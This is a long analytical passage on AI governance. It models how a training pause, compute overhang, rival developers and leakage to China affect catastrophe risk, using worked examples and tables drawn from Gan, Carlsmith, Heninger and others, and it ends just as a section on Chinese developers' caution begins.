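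Δ*H* = *δ* *h*(*F*ₚ) − ∫ *h*(*F*) *t*′(*F*) [*C* / (e^(*γt*(*F*)) + *C*)] d*F*,

with the integral running from *F*ₚ, the capability at which the pause begins, up to 1. Here *δ* is the length of the pause in months. The month in which a developer at full speed would reach capability *F* is *t*(*F*), and *t*′(*F*) is the number of months it would spend per unit of capability there. The constant *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research speed that comes from growing compute. *C* stands for the research missed during the pause. If the pause begins in month *z*, it equals e^(*γz*)(e^(*γδ*) − 1). The fraction in square brackets is the share of its time at each level that the developer saves.

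For a 12-month pause at the start, *C* equals 1. The developer then saves half of its usual time at the first level and about a quarter at the last. It finishes in month 23.2 instead of month 18, so the pause delays the end by 5.2 months. The developer recovers more than half of the lost time, which puts this result between the two accounts of resumption.

In this scenario, the overhang makes the world safer even though nobody learned anything from the pause. Waiting adds little risk because the initial model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, which adds 0.028 over a year. The faster advance afterward reduces cumulative hazard by 0.201. The net reduction is 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 70.3%.

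The result depends heavily on when the pause starts. State hazard in the scenario rises roughly 250-fold between the first milestone and the last, so it is safer to wait while models are weak and then move quickly through the levels where they are dangerous. A later pause keeps a more dangerous model in use. If the pause begins in month 12.8, a year of waiting adds about 0.27, nearly ten times as much as at the start, which cancels the risk avoided by advancing faster afterward. A pause that begins any later raises the probability of catastrophe. If state hazard were the same at every level, even the earliest pause would raise it, because waiting would add 12 months of exposure and the faster advance would remove only 6.8.

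The inputs are judgments. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose most of the other values for illustration, including the even split between state and step hazard. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed, a pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.3 points, and a pause helps only if it begins by month 30. Many people would also put the overall danger far below 75%. Median estimates for such outcomes in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Starting from 10%, and scaling all hazards down together, the same pause would lower the probability by about 1.2 points. The cutoff would stay at month 12.8, because the risk added by waiting and the risk removed by the pause shrink in proportion.

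The model covers risk only until the strongest AI arrives, so it excludes any danger from using that AI. It also assumes that capability research stops completely during the pause, so only compute adds to the overhang. Under a cap on training runs, methods would also improve and add to it.

### When hazard rises faster than speed

The favorable result depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. Under that assumption, a rushed advance is as dangerous per unit of capability as a careful one, but people who worry about an overhang believe that rushing makes each advance more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

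Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine the same question for technology in general. They write that faster progress leaves the total danger of new experiments unchanged if each experiment is equally risky however many others take place at the same time. They compare this to Russian roulette, in which survival depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger, not on how quickly. The newer version of their paper adds the opposite case, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. If hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, so that each increase in speed adds more hazard than the last, faster growth raises the danger from transitions, and there may be a limit to how fast progress can safely go.

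Suppose a gain in capability normally takes ten months and carries a step hazard of 0.01 a month, or 0.10 in total. A developer that moves twice as fast finishes in five months. If monthly hazard is proportional to speed, it rises to 0.02 and the total is still 0.10. If monthly hazard is proportional to the square of speed, it rises to 0.04 and the total doubles to 0.20. In general, if monthly hazard is proportional to speed to the power *p*, the total hazard of a given gain is proportional to speed to the power *p* − 1.

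Safety research could offset the increase. In Gan's model, safety knowledge *S* multiplies all hazard by e^(−*S*), so halving the hazard requires *S* to rise by ln 2, or 0.693. That takes about eight months at the model's fitted rate of 0.086 a month. The rate is a judgment. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause for safety work would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's estimate for a regime of outside safety assessments.

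The square rule also changes the conclusion about the pause as a whole. The table compares Gan's result for a 12-month pause at the start with the result for the same scenario under the square rule, which Gan does not calculate. Both assume the same hazard at full speed and no benefit from safety research.

| Source of hazard | No pause | Pause, hazard proportional to speed | Pause, hazard rising with the square of speed |
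|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting during the pause | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| State hazard while advancing | 0.693 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Step hazard | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.980 |
| Total | 1.386 | 1.213 | 1.500 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 70.3% | 77.7% |

Under the square rule, the pause raises the probability of catastrophe by 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The pause has no net effect if hazard grows with speed to the power of about 1.6. Belrose's argument about feedback implies that the true power, which nobody has measured, is well above 1, because researchers with half as much time for each model will catch fewer of its faults.

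The reversal is modest, however. It adds a net 0.114 to cumulative hazard, which about one month of safety learning at the fitted rate would cancel. That is far less than the eight months in the simpler example, partly because the developer moves at twice its usual speed only at first and partly because safety knowledge also lowers state hazard. A developer at full speed spends 2.9 months in the upper half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies, compared with about 2.1 months after the pause. Losing three or four weeks matters to researchers who are trying to correct a dangerous model, but they had little time there in Gan's scenario even without the pause. Belrose expected progress to be slow without a pause, and on that assumption a rebound could take away more of their time.

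### Overhangs in other technologies

No broad restriction on AI training has yet begun and ended, so there is no direct evidence of what follows one. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for precedents in other technologies. Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The graphs came from 21 case studies by AI Impacts and a database of 135 cost and production histories. Where a graph had that shape, Heninger checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the growth afterward. A pause caused by a hard technical problem would be weak evidence about the effects of regulation. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

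Only one case, the land speed record, came close. The record stopped rising in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and made no significant progress until 1963. It then rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend, before stalling again. During the pause, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, which became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. The car that broke the record in 1963 had one, so an important input that improved during the pause produced a burst of progress later, as the overhang argument predicts. But few people put money into breaking the record, and a better-funded effort might have fitted a jet engine to a car years earlier.

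Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators showed a similar pattern on the graph, but for internal reasons. It slowed as one design reached its limits and sped up when engineers found another. The fourth generation of optical cable needed three changes at once, while most generations had needed one. Heninger found no usable data on production costs for alcohol in the United States, which had seemed a promising case because industrial methods improved during Prohibition (1920 to 1933). Americans also drank less after Prohibition than before it.

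People expect little catch-up when restrictions end in other industries, such as nuclear power. Reactors were becoming cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. Nobody predicts a cut by a factor of about a million, which is what extending the old trend to the present would imply.

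Heninger concluded that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible, but that progress would more likely resume at about the same rate as before or more slowly. One reason is that temporary restrictions rarely end completely. After scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, they replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. A ban also makes investors and students doubt a technology's future. Skilled people who have changed careers return slowly after the ban ends, even if money returns soon. The technology's inputs also improve more slowly when the restricted technology accounts for much of the demand for them.

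These explanations also limit what the search can show. If restrictions seldom end completely, the historical record contains few cases in which an overhang could have appeared. The negative result is then better evidence about whether governments will lift a restriction than about what happens if they do. A training limit with a fixed end date would be unlike most of the sample. In the one partial match, record-breaking cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engine development did not depend on them. AI chips are an intermediate case, because training is an important use, but companies would keep buying chips to run the models they already had.

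After Heninger published the results, a reader suggested a case the search had missed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of battleships the great powers could build, and the limits lapsed in 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in the meantime, and during the Second World War the United States built aircraft carriers in large numbers. By one set of figures, the US Navy's total tonnage grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

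Heninger looked at naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011 and at first saw signs of an overhang for the United States and possibly Italy, but for no other great power. A naval history writer known as Bean then persuaded Heninger that the data were unreliable. They combined warships with auxiliary vessels and active ships with those in reserve, and some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Readers also disagreed about what caused the growth. One saw the carriers as a clear case of better technology going into use all at once after a period of restraint. Another replied that the United States built so many ships because it was at war, and would have done so with or without a treaty.

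The second explanation seems stronger, because a country's naval tonnage depends mostly on the international situation. The case is still relevant to AI, since an agreement to limit AI might also collapse because its members had become enemies. They would then have both a stock of unused chips and an urgent reason to use them.

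## How rivals respond when one developer holds back

A restriction may bind only one developer, because that developer chose it or its government imposed it. Some of the work that developer gives up can then shift to its rivals, an effect called leakage, as economists call it in climate policy. If a carbon tax cuts emissions at home by 100 tons, and foreign factories that take over the orders emit 30 tons more, leakage is 30%.

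If leakage is below 100%, a restriction reduces total harm. But leakage can exceed 100% if the work moves to someone who does it more dangerously, as when dirty foreign factories replace clean domestic ones. The AI equivalent is development moving to a less careful company or country.

### How development moves to a rival

Customers who want the strongest model can switch when a rival releases a better one, and the rival then spends their payments on chips. A company that holds back may not lose customers immediately. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that slower research leaves more compute for serving customers at a given level of capability. The company could therefore sell its existing models more cheaply for a while.

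Investors may also prefer whichever company they expect to lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes AI companies as in an outright race for market share and investors' cash. Talk of danger does not seem to deter investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But a company can warn of danger without giving up ground to its rivals, and investors might react differently if it did give up ground.

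Researchers who want to work on the strongest models may leave for a developer that still builds them, taking their knowledge of unpublished methods with them. Other researchers may prefer the more careful employer, so restraint could also attract staff.

A rival cannot easily tell whether a developer that announces a pause has really stopped, and if it suspects hidden progress, it has a reason to keep going. Gan cites a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. But a developer that keeps its methods private while it holds back gives its followers less to copy.

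Finally, restraint uses up the developer's lead. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race." A developer six months ahead can burn its lead by spending up to six months on safety and still arrive first, but if everyone races to build a lead to burn later, nobody may have much of one. A developer that drops out accepts that others will overtake it. Those rivals still pose the danger it wanted to avoid, but it can put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use.

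The same worry arises between countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." He still argues that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

### A worked example of leakage

Suppose a careful developer has a 70% chance of being the first to build a very powerful AI, and a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it is. Its only rival arrives first in the remaining 30% of cases and carries a risk of 25%. If only the first arrival matters, the total risk is

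0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 25% = 14.5%.

The careful developer now slows down to do more safety work. Its own risk falls to 6%, but its chance of arriving first falls to 40%:

0.40 × 6% + 0.60 × 25% = 17.4%.

The developer has made its own AI safer but increased the total risk. Its contribution to that risk falls by 4.6 percentage points, from 7 to 2.4, while the rival's rises by 7.5 points, from 7.5 to 15. Leakage is 7.5/4.6, or about 163%.

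The restraint would have helped if the careful developer's chance of arriving first had stayed above about 55%. In general, let *q* be that chance before the restraint and *q*′ the chance afterward. Let *r* and *r*′ be the developer's own risk before and after, and *R* the rival's. Restraint lowers the total risk if

*q*′ > *q* (*R* − *r*) / (*R* − *r*′).

With *q* at 70% and *r* at 10%, the break-even point depends on the other two numbers as follows:

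| Rival's risk | Careful developer's risk after restraint | Chance of arriving first must stay above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 12% | 6% | 23% |
| 25% | 6% | 55% |
| 25% | 2% | 46% |
| 50% | 6% | 64% |

If both developers start out equally careful, restraint helps no matter how much of the lead a developer gives up, because the outcome is no worse if the rival arrives first. The more dangerous the rival is, the less of its lead a careful developer can give up before restraint does more harm than good.

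Developers could well differ this much. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends heavily on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can see inside the model, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong. But developers are poor judges of their rivals. A developer that estimates a rival's risk at 25% when it is actually 12% will refuse to slow down for fear of raising the total risk, even though slowing down would have lowered the total from 10.6% to 9.6%.

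The example also assumes the rival's risk stays at 25%, but the rival might take more care with less competitive pressure from behind or ahead. If its risk fell to about 20%, the careful developer's restraint would leave the overall risk unchanged, despite the lost lead.

### Whether rivals press on regardless

Carlsmith examines the rival's choice with a two-country example. If your country builds superintelligent AI and the other does not, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If the other country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise that country shapes the world order. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between those two orders.

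If the other country is going to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, because arriving first lowers the risk of extinction and leads to an outcome you prefer. In a prisoner's dilemma, you would also do better by rushing when the other side waits, so both sides rush even though both would prefer that neither did. But here, rushing while the other side waits raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and a more favorable world order may not be worth the added risk.

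To see when it is worth it, give extinction a value of 0, a world led by your country a value of 1, and a world led by the other country a value of 0.5. These values are illustrative and do not come from Carlsmith. The order that follows if both wait is worth 0.75. If both rush, assume that each is equally likely to arrive first and that only the first arrival poses a risk. Your expected results are then:

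| | Other country waits | Other country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Your best choice is to do whatever the other country does. If the other country sees its choice the same way, both waiting and both rushing are stable outcomes. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice if you think the other country is more than about 46% likely to wait. Carlsmith warns that expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. A government that announces that its opponent will surely rush gives the opponent a reason to do so.

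The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if you consider a world led by the other country less than a ninth as good as one led by your own. Cooperation can also be easier than in a stag hunt. If both countries build the AI and their safety efforts fail independently, humanity has only a 20% chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.4). Rushing against a rival that rushes is then worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from waiting, so waiting is better whatever the other side does.

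All this assumes that both sides believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that an actor who thinks the risk is imaginary may rush no matter what others do, and would not want an agreement for everyone to slow down. With such a rival, the worked example applies unchanged, and a careful developer's restraint may well make matters worse.

Public statements by AI companies in 2026 suggest that at least some rivals would consider slowing down together. Karpf reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. But it is easy to agree in public, and Karpf adds that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit Anthropic.

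### Models of a race

The formal study of AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, published in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. The winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster, but taking more care slows a team down, so every team that wants to be first has a reason to take less. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with their hostility to one another. It also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This appears compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding about hidden capabilities, because the two models concern different problems. A team that sees a rival is close may be tempted to take less care, but a mutual slowdown requires each side to see that the other has slowed.

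Gan's November 2026 paper adds numbers. It covers the same period as Gan's pause model, but with three competing developers. They each choose a constant share of their compute for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three companies. If there is none, each company keeps a basic value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times that value. A developer's expected payoff is

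e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*Πp* + *B*).

The first factor is the chance of survival, where *H* is now the cumulative hazard from all three developers. The second reduces the payoff by 0.25% for each month until the developer finishes in month *T*. In the last factor, *B* is the basic value, *Π* is the prize and *p* is the chance of winning it. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by about 1.08. A developer with a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

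Suppose one of three developers considers taking a month longer. Waiting reduces its payoff by 0.25%, and the worse odds of winning reduce it by another 2.5%, so it will accept the delay only if its own restraint reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.0275. Because each developer controls only a third of the industry's hazard, a month's delay by all three would have to reduce hazard by about 0.083 before any one of them would choose to delay alone. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them, no developer falls behind a rival. The industry then accepts a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.0025, about 1/33 of the 0.083 required when each developer decides alone.

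Gan's results for different forms of competition are:

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
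| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan attributes the gap between 75% and 6% to developers competing for the prize and to each ignoring the share of the danger that falls on the others. Removing the competition closes 91% of the gap if done first, but only 39% if done after making each developer count the full hazard of its own research. The two effects multiply each other, so neither percentage alone measures the importance of the prize.

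The common rule comes close to a ban on capability research. The developers still finish because compute doubles every six months in the model, which makes it nearly 3,000 times as large after 69 months. Safety research continues throughout, and the 51 extra months cut the hazard at the final level of capability about 80-fold. These results depend heavily on both assumptions. Companies might not keep buying chips at that rate when almost none of the chips produce better models, and Gan set the rate of safety learning by judgment alone. Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, a month's delay would add danger at every research share, and even a common rule would not slow the developers down.

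### One developer's restraint in Gan's model

Gan also held one of the three developers at a lower research share and calculated how the other two would respond. When no developer is held back, all three use a 50% share and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if the same share binds all three | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
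|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one developer almost stops, the other two slow down as well, which adds slightly to the safety benefit. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61%. Their slowing lowers it by another four percentage points.

If one of three developers almost stops, its rivals slow down. The developer holding back has almost no chance of the prize, so each rival has nearly an even chance, and a further month's lead adds proportionally less to what it already expects to earn. The response to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a company's basic value and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's central case is exactly at this boundary.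 With five developers, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 15 times the basic value, so leakage through rivals speeding up is more likely in a crowded industry.

These results leave out most of what made the worked example go wrong. Gan's three developers are equally careful, so the work cannot move to a more dangerous company. The hazard also comes from all of them, whoever arrives first. A restrained developer's compute keeps doubling at the same rate as its rivals', so it never loses customers, investors or staff to them. Of the channels described earlier, only the lost lead remains. The 27% is therefore better evidence about whether equally careful rivals would speed up than about whether a careful company should let a careless one pass it.

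Gan does not expect a voluntary promise by all three developers to hold. If they all kept to the common rule's research share, each would gain by moving faster, secretly or openly, because it would improve its own odds of winning the prize and bear only a third of the extra hazard.

### When developers publish everything

In the model, the race slows without any imposed limit on research if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All three developers then work from the same frontier, so none can win the prize by moving faster. Each developer's research also advances all three companies, so it accounts for the whole increase in hazard when deciding how much research to do. With both reasons to race gone, the average research share falls to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule.

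Gan calls this open source in its ideal form and lists several ways real releases fall short. A developer that publishes after a delay keeps a head start until then. If it holds some findings back, it has a private reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model omits. Gan treats the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the calculation also leaves out terrorists and others who might misuse published findings. Full publication could stop the race between three companies while giving many more people the means to build dangerous models.

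### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, as they were in the pause model. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and set the value of a head start so that half would be their best choice. The calculation therefore estimates how much a common rule would slow companies that race this fast, but it is not evidence that they do.

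The direction of the result stays the same under some other assumptions. If the racing period lasts 36 months, a common rule stretches it to 84. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and a racing developer demands about seven times as much safety from a month of delay as the industry would, instead of 33 times. The prize also explains less of the gap in risk, 44% compared with 65% in the central case, averaged over the two orders of removal.

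The calibration fails if the racing period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. In either case, no value of a head start makes a 50% research share the best choice for all three developers. The median estimates from surveys of AI researchers, given earlier, fall below the 11.8% limit. At such low risks, developers would go even faster, because impatience and disregard for the danger to others would push them past 50% even without a prize.

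Each developer in the model also picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period. Real companies watch each other and adjust, so they could reward a rival's restraint by slowing down or punish its cheating by speeding up. Gan says such strategies, and leads that rivals can observe, could change the speed of the race and its welfare effects.

### The White House accord

Gan applies the model to a voluntary agreement from the autumn of 2026. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A wire report in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

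- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and the text leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

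Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. The quoted text supports both observations. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanisms, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Companies must fix the problems that their controls and auditors find, which might delay a particular model. But the quoted text sets no deadline for repairs and does not require a company to stop training in the meantime.

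In the model, audits can make AI safer only by increasing safety work or making it more productive, and developers use part of that gain to go faster. If the accord led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing developers would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If safety research instead became 25% more productive, the probability would fall to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which would leave it at 66%. Both are large reductions for an agreement that does not limit speed. However, Gan did not estimate how much safety work the accord will produce.

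Views differ on whether the accord is a first step. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. In Gan's model, enforcing the four layers would still leave each company free to choose its own speed. Adding a speed limit would raise legal questions, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. It would also raise the problem of leakage again, because all six signatories are American and the limit would not bind developers in other countries.

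## Evidence on who catches up and how careful they are

A limit that applies only to American companies raises the danger from abroad if foreign developers could take the lead and would then be less careful than the companies they overtook. Most of the evidence on both points concerns China.

### The size of the American lead

American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at about four to eight months.

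Government tests give similar figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of roughly six months. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

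The gap depends on the skill, and it can change within weeks. The ExploitBench benchmark tests how far a model can get in turning 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the strongest models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks. According to a news story by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai reported in August that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

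The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that people can no longer assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. It cites GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But a five-month lag is within the AI Futures Project's range. The gap may also have widened since then. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

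Some comparisons measure the gap in scores instead of time, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, based on Stanford's AI Index. Converting that into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. If the best score rose by 5% a year, the follower would need about six and a half months to make up 2.7%.

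Public comparisons also mainly cover released models. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead is larger than these figures show.

### Copying from the leader

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted. That is longer than their current lag because much of their progress comes from American work, and they would have no new American work to copy.

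A developer can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Chinese developers also use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they could steal unpublished algorithms or entire models.

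The difference between the two estimates implies how much copying matters. Suppose China is six months behind and would need 12 months to reach a frontier that has stopped moving. It would then make six months' worth of progress in a year, half its usual pace, so the other half must have come from the leader's continuing work. With a lag of four months its pace would fall to a third, and with a lag of eight months to two thirds. In general, if the lead is *L* months and a fraction *c* of the follower's progress depends on new work by the leader, the leader can halt for

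*L* / (1 − *c*)

months before the follower draws level.

The formula also covers a slowdown, if the amount the follower can copy falls in proportion to the leader's pace. Suppose American developers work at half speed for 24 months and make 12 months of progress. Chinese developers would work at three quarters of their usual pace and make 18 months of progress, which closes the six-month gap. The United States would have delayed its own progress by 12 months, the same as with a complete halt. Without copying, the same lead would allow only six months of delay. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that American action alone can gain at most about a year.

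The one-year estimate is a judgment, however, and Chinese developers might catch up sooner. If American companies kept selling their existing models during a halt, Chinese developers could keep distilling from them until they caught up. They would then have no one ahead of them to copy, so a halt might do more to stop them from overtaking American companies than to stop them from catching up.

Copying may also work better for some skills than for others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak results in cyber tests. Safeguards on American models plausibly block the cyber answers a copier would need. Ahmed names a crackdown on distillation as one cause of the widening gap, which would also fit a large role for copying. But Ahmed also names export controls and China's still-maturing chip technology, and the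 effects of the three are hard to separate.

The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might obtain it soon after they do. Companies that slowed down and improved their security could have a larger lead at the most dangerous levels, in which case restraint would reduce leakage instead of causing it.

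A year is probably not long enough to improve security that much. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, sees no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years without either a pause that could itself last years or a security effort that would slow the company just as much.

All these estimates treat the United States as a single developer. If one American company halts alone, its closest followers may be other American companies, and China's lag does not measure how soon those companies would pass it.

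### Catching up with less compute

The catch-up time can also be worked out from compute. Suppose a follower knows all of the leader's methods but has only a fraction *f* of its compute. The leader stops improving, and the follower keeps the chips it has. It draws level once better methods have made up for the missing chips, which takes

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln *g*

years, where *g* is the factor by which methods improve each year. At the sixfold rate used earlier, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A follower with a hundredth needs exactly twice as long, about 31 months.

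Carlsmith obtained much longer times for the same two cases, a little over two years with 10% of the compute and about four and a half years with 1%. Carlsmith used a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, so methods improve about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, which implies that a follower with 10% of the compute would need 17 to 47 months.

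| Follower's progress | Months needed with 10% of the compute | Months needed with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve sixfold a year | 15 | 31 |
| Methods improve 3.5-fold a year | 22 | 44 |
| Methods improve 2.8-fold a year (Carlsmith) | 27 | 53 |
| Methods improve 2.45-fold a year | 31 | 62 |
| Methods improve sixfold a year and compute doubles every year | 11 | 22 |

The 2.45-fold row shows the case where half of the sixfold improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from the leader and ended when the leader stopped. The follower would then need twice as long. A follower that keeps buying chips needs less time.

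The calculation helps explain why a follower's lag can be shorter than its catch-up time even if it copies nothing. Suppose leader and follower both quadruple their compute every year and share methods that improve sixfold a year. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is ln 10 / ln 24 = 0.72 years behind, or about nine months. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in about nine months if it kept quadrupling its compute as methods improved, but in about 15 months if it could rely only on better methods.

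Carlsmith was thinking mainly of a rogue actor that keeps working while everyone else observes an agreement. Such an actor might need even more than 31 months, because it could run few experiments with 1% of the usual compute. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause reduces the number of people and chips devoted to AI, but adds that AI systems that do research could speed it up.

Taking algorithmic progress into account, Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody would build AI capable of ending the world. The sixfold rate makes that harder. If the coalition overlooked an actor with a tenth of its compute, the actor could match the coalition's best models in a little over a year. For the coalition to have two and a half years, inspectors would have to find every group of chips with more than about 1% of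 its compute. A coalition has more time if it stops well short of building dangerous models, because an actor that matched its best models would not yet have dangerous ones.

### American customers of Chinese models

One could take American companies' use of Chinese models as a sign that work moves to China when American developers hold back. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy.

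This is weak evidence of leakage, because the committees' explanation has little to do with restraint. Chinese models are cheap, companies can adapt them to their needs, and they perform nearly as well as frontier models. The committees also found that no American open-weight model competes with them on price and performance. A company that wants a cheap model to sort customer messages would choose a Chinese one whether or not American developers were working at full speed on much stronger models. To measure leakage, a researcher would have to count the customers who switched after an American restriction and subtract those who would have switched anyway.

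New customers also do little to speed up a developer that they don't pay. According to the committees, leading Chinese developers are losing large sums and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute. More users may start paying, because some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Adoption does show that American businesses are willing to run Chinese models, so customers might switch quickly if American models fell behind.

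### How careful Chinese developers are

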